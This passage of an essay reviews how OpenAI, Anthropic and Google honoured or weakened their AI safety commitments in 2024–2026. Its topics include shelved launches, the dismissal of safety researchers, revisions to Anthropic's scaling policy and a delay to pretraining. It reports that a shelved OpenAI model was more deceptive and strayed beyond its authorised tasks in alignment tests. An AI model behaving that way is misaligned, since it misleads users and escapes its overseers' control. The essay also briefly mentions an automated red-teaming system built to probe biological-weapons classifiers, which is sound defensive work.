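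OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

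In late September 2026, bad results in alignment tests were enough to stop a major OpenAI launch. OpenAI gave up fairly little, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and an assistant that deceives people is a bad product anyway. But in April 2025, despite some expert testers' doubts, it had released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, so this looks like a real change in what the company does.

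Events soon afterwards suggested the opposite. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that it said an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

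The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the dismissals without knowing what information was shared. A company can have strict rules about secrets and also care about safety, particularly when it is worried about theft of its models. But some people had reason to be suspicious, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public, and said it had never taken anyone's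 shares. Whoever is right, the dismissals make outside review harder, because evaluators depend on employees to answer awkward questions, and after October OpenAI employees may well want legal advice before answering.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. It made the public commitment within about six months, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy tied capability levels to required protections, and Anthropic said it would pause if it reached a level before the protections were ready. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

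As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public promise not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But the first version had allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that the promise was therefore always conditional in principle, though many people read it as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

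Anthropic's lapses were small at first. In its revision log, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

The policy also led Anthropic to take an expensive step in May 2025, when it switched on its third level of protection, including its biological weapons classifiers. Eight days earlier, it had revised the policy so that this level no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing a model. That's plausible, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

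Anthropic made the main revision in February 2026. On February 10, it wrote that it was becoming increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On February 24, it replaced the whole policy with a version that contained neither the threshold nor the promise to pause.

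| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless a rival is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all close rivals can show that they have contained the risk |
| Security once AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Strong enough to stop theft by a state | Ambitious research projects; the old standard is now a recommendation for the whole industry |
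| A strong argument that the risk is acceptable | Required | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Report on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought the old rules discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had reached a threshold would trigger very burdensome measures.

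Williams and Freund初 disliked the revision at first but later came to favor it. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and done so, kept the promise but used the exception, or openly dropped it. They prefer the third option, and value the new risk reports because these cover models the company uses internally and explain why it decided to continue. They still worry that Anthropic largely assesses itself and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

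Anthropic's policy still requires a delay if the company clearly leads or if all its rivals have contained the risk. Neither condition is met in the most likely situation, where Anthropic has a close rival with weak safeguards, so the policy wouldn't oblige it to wait. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it used to promise more.

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the new threshold for AI-assisted research, roughly a doubling of the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases this claim on what it expects from future models. The safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that this model probably hadn't met the threshold.

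The old policy would have required Anthropic to secure a model that reached this level against theft by states before going on, whereas the new one requires it to pursue its own published goals and report on them. Anthropic can say that this supports its argument about honesty, because it declared the threshold met once doing so no longer forced it to stop. But securities law gave it a separate reason to be frank that month.

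Anthropic has met some of those goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic judges that the system does at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. On the second promise of 2023, Amodei writes that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company.

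### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and was moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work.

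Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay would use up half of it.

Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, which projects when AI will reach various levels of ability with and without a given policy. The group thinks the figure is slightly too low.

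The number is so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining waits. A simplified calculation, which isn't the project's own, shows why this matters. If the next model would make Anthropic's researchers 6% faster and they get it 42 days late, they lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. In the meantime, they can also improve the methods they will use to train it.

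Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, while Lifland is estimating how much time it gives everyone else. Both could be right, since customers will have to wait longer for the next Claude even if the research hardly slows. But if Anthropic loses only a few days of research, it should be able to recover quickly, and it is giving up less than a six-week delay suggests.

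Anthropic's less prominent measure, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, may have a larger effect. The wait repeats with each model and slows the research itself. Lifland projects that if Anthropic continued the waits as AI progress accelerates, they would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

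Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another reader listed several other sacrifices, including the transfer of researchers to safety work. The pause in releases also began only three weeks after Anthropic's latest launch, so Anthropic would lose little from it until a successor was ready.

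*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news of the delay, a gain of more than $100 billion at the valuation of the share sale. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. The company also had a reputation to repair. The day before its shares began trading, critics led by the Center for AI Safety published a statement against it. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

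Still, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. If so, it is the year's only training pause that a company chose before something went wrong. Anthropic has not yet made the new steps a rule, though. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current, and Amodei writes only that he hopes to formalise the steps over time.

### Google's assistants and the study's advice

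Google made no promises in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, so the fairest test is whether its later products match the study's recommendations. They mostly don't match those on human-like design. Gabriel and colleagues suggested that developers consider limiting first-person language and other features that make an assistant seem human. In August 2024, four months after the study, Google launched Gemini Live, a spoken version of its assistant that offers a choice of natural voices and lets people interrupt it. In 2025 it offered developers a version that detects emotion in a person's voice and adjusts its reply.

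Google has been more careful about relationships. After the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated Gemini a high risk for children and teenagers in September 2025, the company said it had safeguards to stop its models from having conversations that seem like real relationships. When it prepared to offer Gemini to children under 13, it advised parents to explain that the assistant isn't human. Both measures fit the study's advice against creating emotional dependence, but concern about children was widespread by then, and Google faced lawsuits over Character.AI.

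The record on privacy is mixed too. In August 2025 Gemini began remembering details from earlier conversations unless users turned this off. At the same time, Google introduced temporary chats, which it doesn't use for personalisation or training. In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's email, photos, searches and YouTube history. Gabriel and colleagues had worried about assistants combining information from settings that people usually keep apart, as this feature does. But the feature is off unless the user turns it on, and Google says Gemini tries not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. This is much how an assistant would behave if it followed the study's account of privacy.

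Google's safety reports have improved from a poor start. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published no safety information about it until about three weeks later. Critics said this broke a commitment Google had made at an international summit in Seoul. For Gemini 3 Pro that November, Google published a separate report on severe risks and had several outside groups, including the UK institute, test the model. It had also added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tests for. But these reports mostly cover what a model can do in a test, and the study also called for developers to find out how people fare after months with an assistant.

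No published evidence shows that the study caused any of this. Google's framework for severe risks appeared only a month after the study, so the company must already have been working on it. Privacy law and competition explain the other choices at least as well. The best evidence of influence is the report that technical staff at DeepMind use the study's four-party account to assess models, but that doesn't show what they changed as a result.

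In February 2025 Google dropped a promise it had kept in its AI principles since 2018, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who co-wrote the study, explained the new principles by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. The study had made no recommendation on weapons, so Google wasn't ignoring its own researchers, but the change let it enter a market that it had previously ruled out.

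### Costs and benefits to the companies

| Action | What it cost the company | How it also served the company | Earlier promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes its cap on returns | Some trust | Easier to raise money | Abandoned |
| OpenAI keeps its nonprofit in control | Some freedom | Approval from two attorneys general | Kept, at least in law |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A launch, for about a month | Avoided selling a deceptive assistant | None so specific |
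| Anthropic adds biological weapons classifiers | Up to about 5% of the cost of running some models | Less blame if there is an attack | Kept |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Some trust | Free to keep up with rivals | Rewritten |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Six weeks or more | Better protection for its most valuable asset | None |
| Google drops its exclusions on weapons and surveillance | Some trust | Access to military customers | Abandoned |

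OpenAI and Anthropic each weakened a promise when it became hard to keep. OpenAI's profit cap got in the way when it needed tens of billions of dollars, and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause when its models were approaching a level that might have required a pause. Both companies gave reasons, and Anthropic's are better than most. But outsiders can't rely much on a voluntary promise if the company can rewrite it just before it takes effect.

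The actions that slowed development in 2026 were mostly ones nobody had promised. They lasted from eleven days to several weeks, and each company decided for itself when to start again. One would expect a worried company in a race to behave this way, but a company that cared mainly about its reputation might do the same, especially after an embarrassing incident. The pauses are therefore only weak evidence of real concern. The classifiers are better evidence, because their cost continues for as long as the models are in use and few customers would notice if they were removed.

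Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a large part of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice.

Amodei's best example is probably Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. His January 2026 essay warned about domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A few weeks later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for either purpose, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Few companies would provoke their own government for publicity, but the publicity was good, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.
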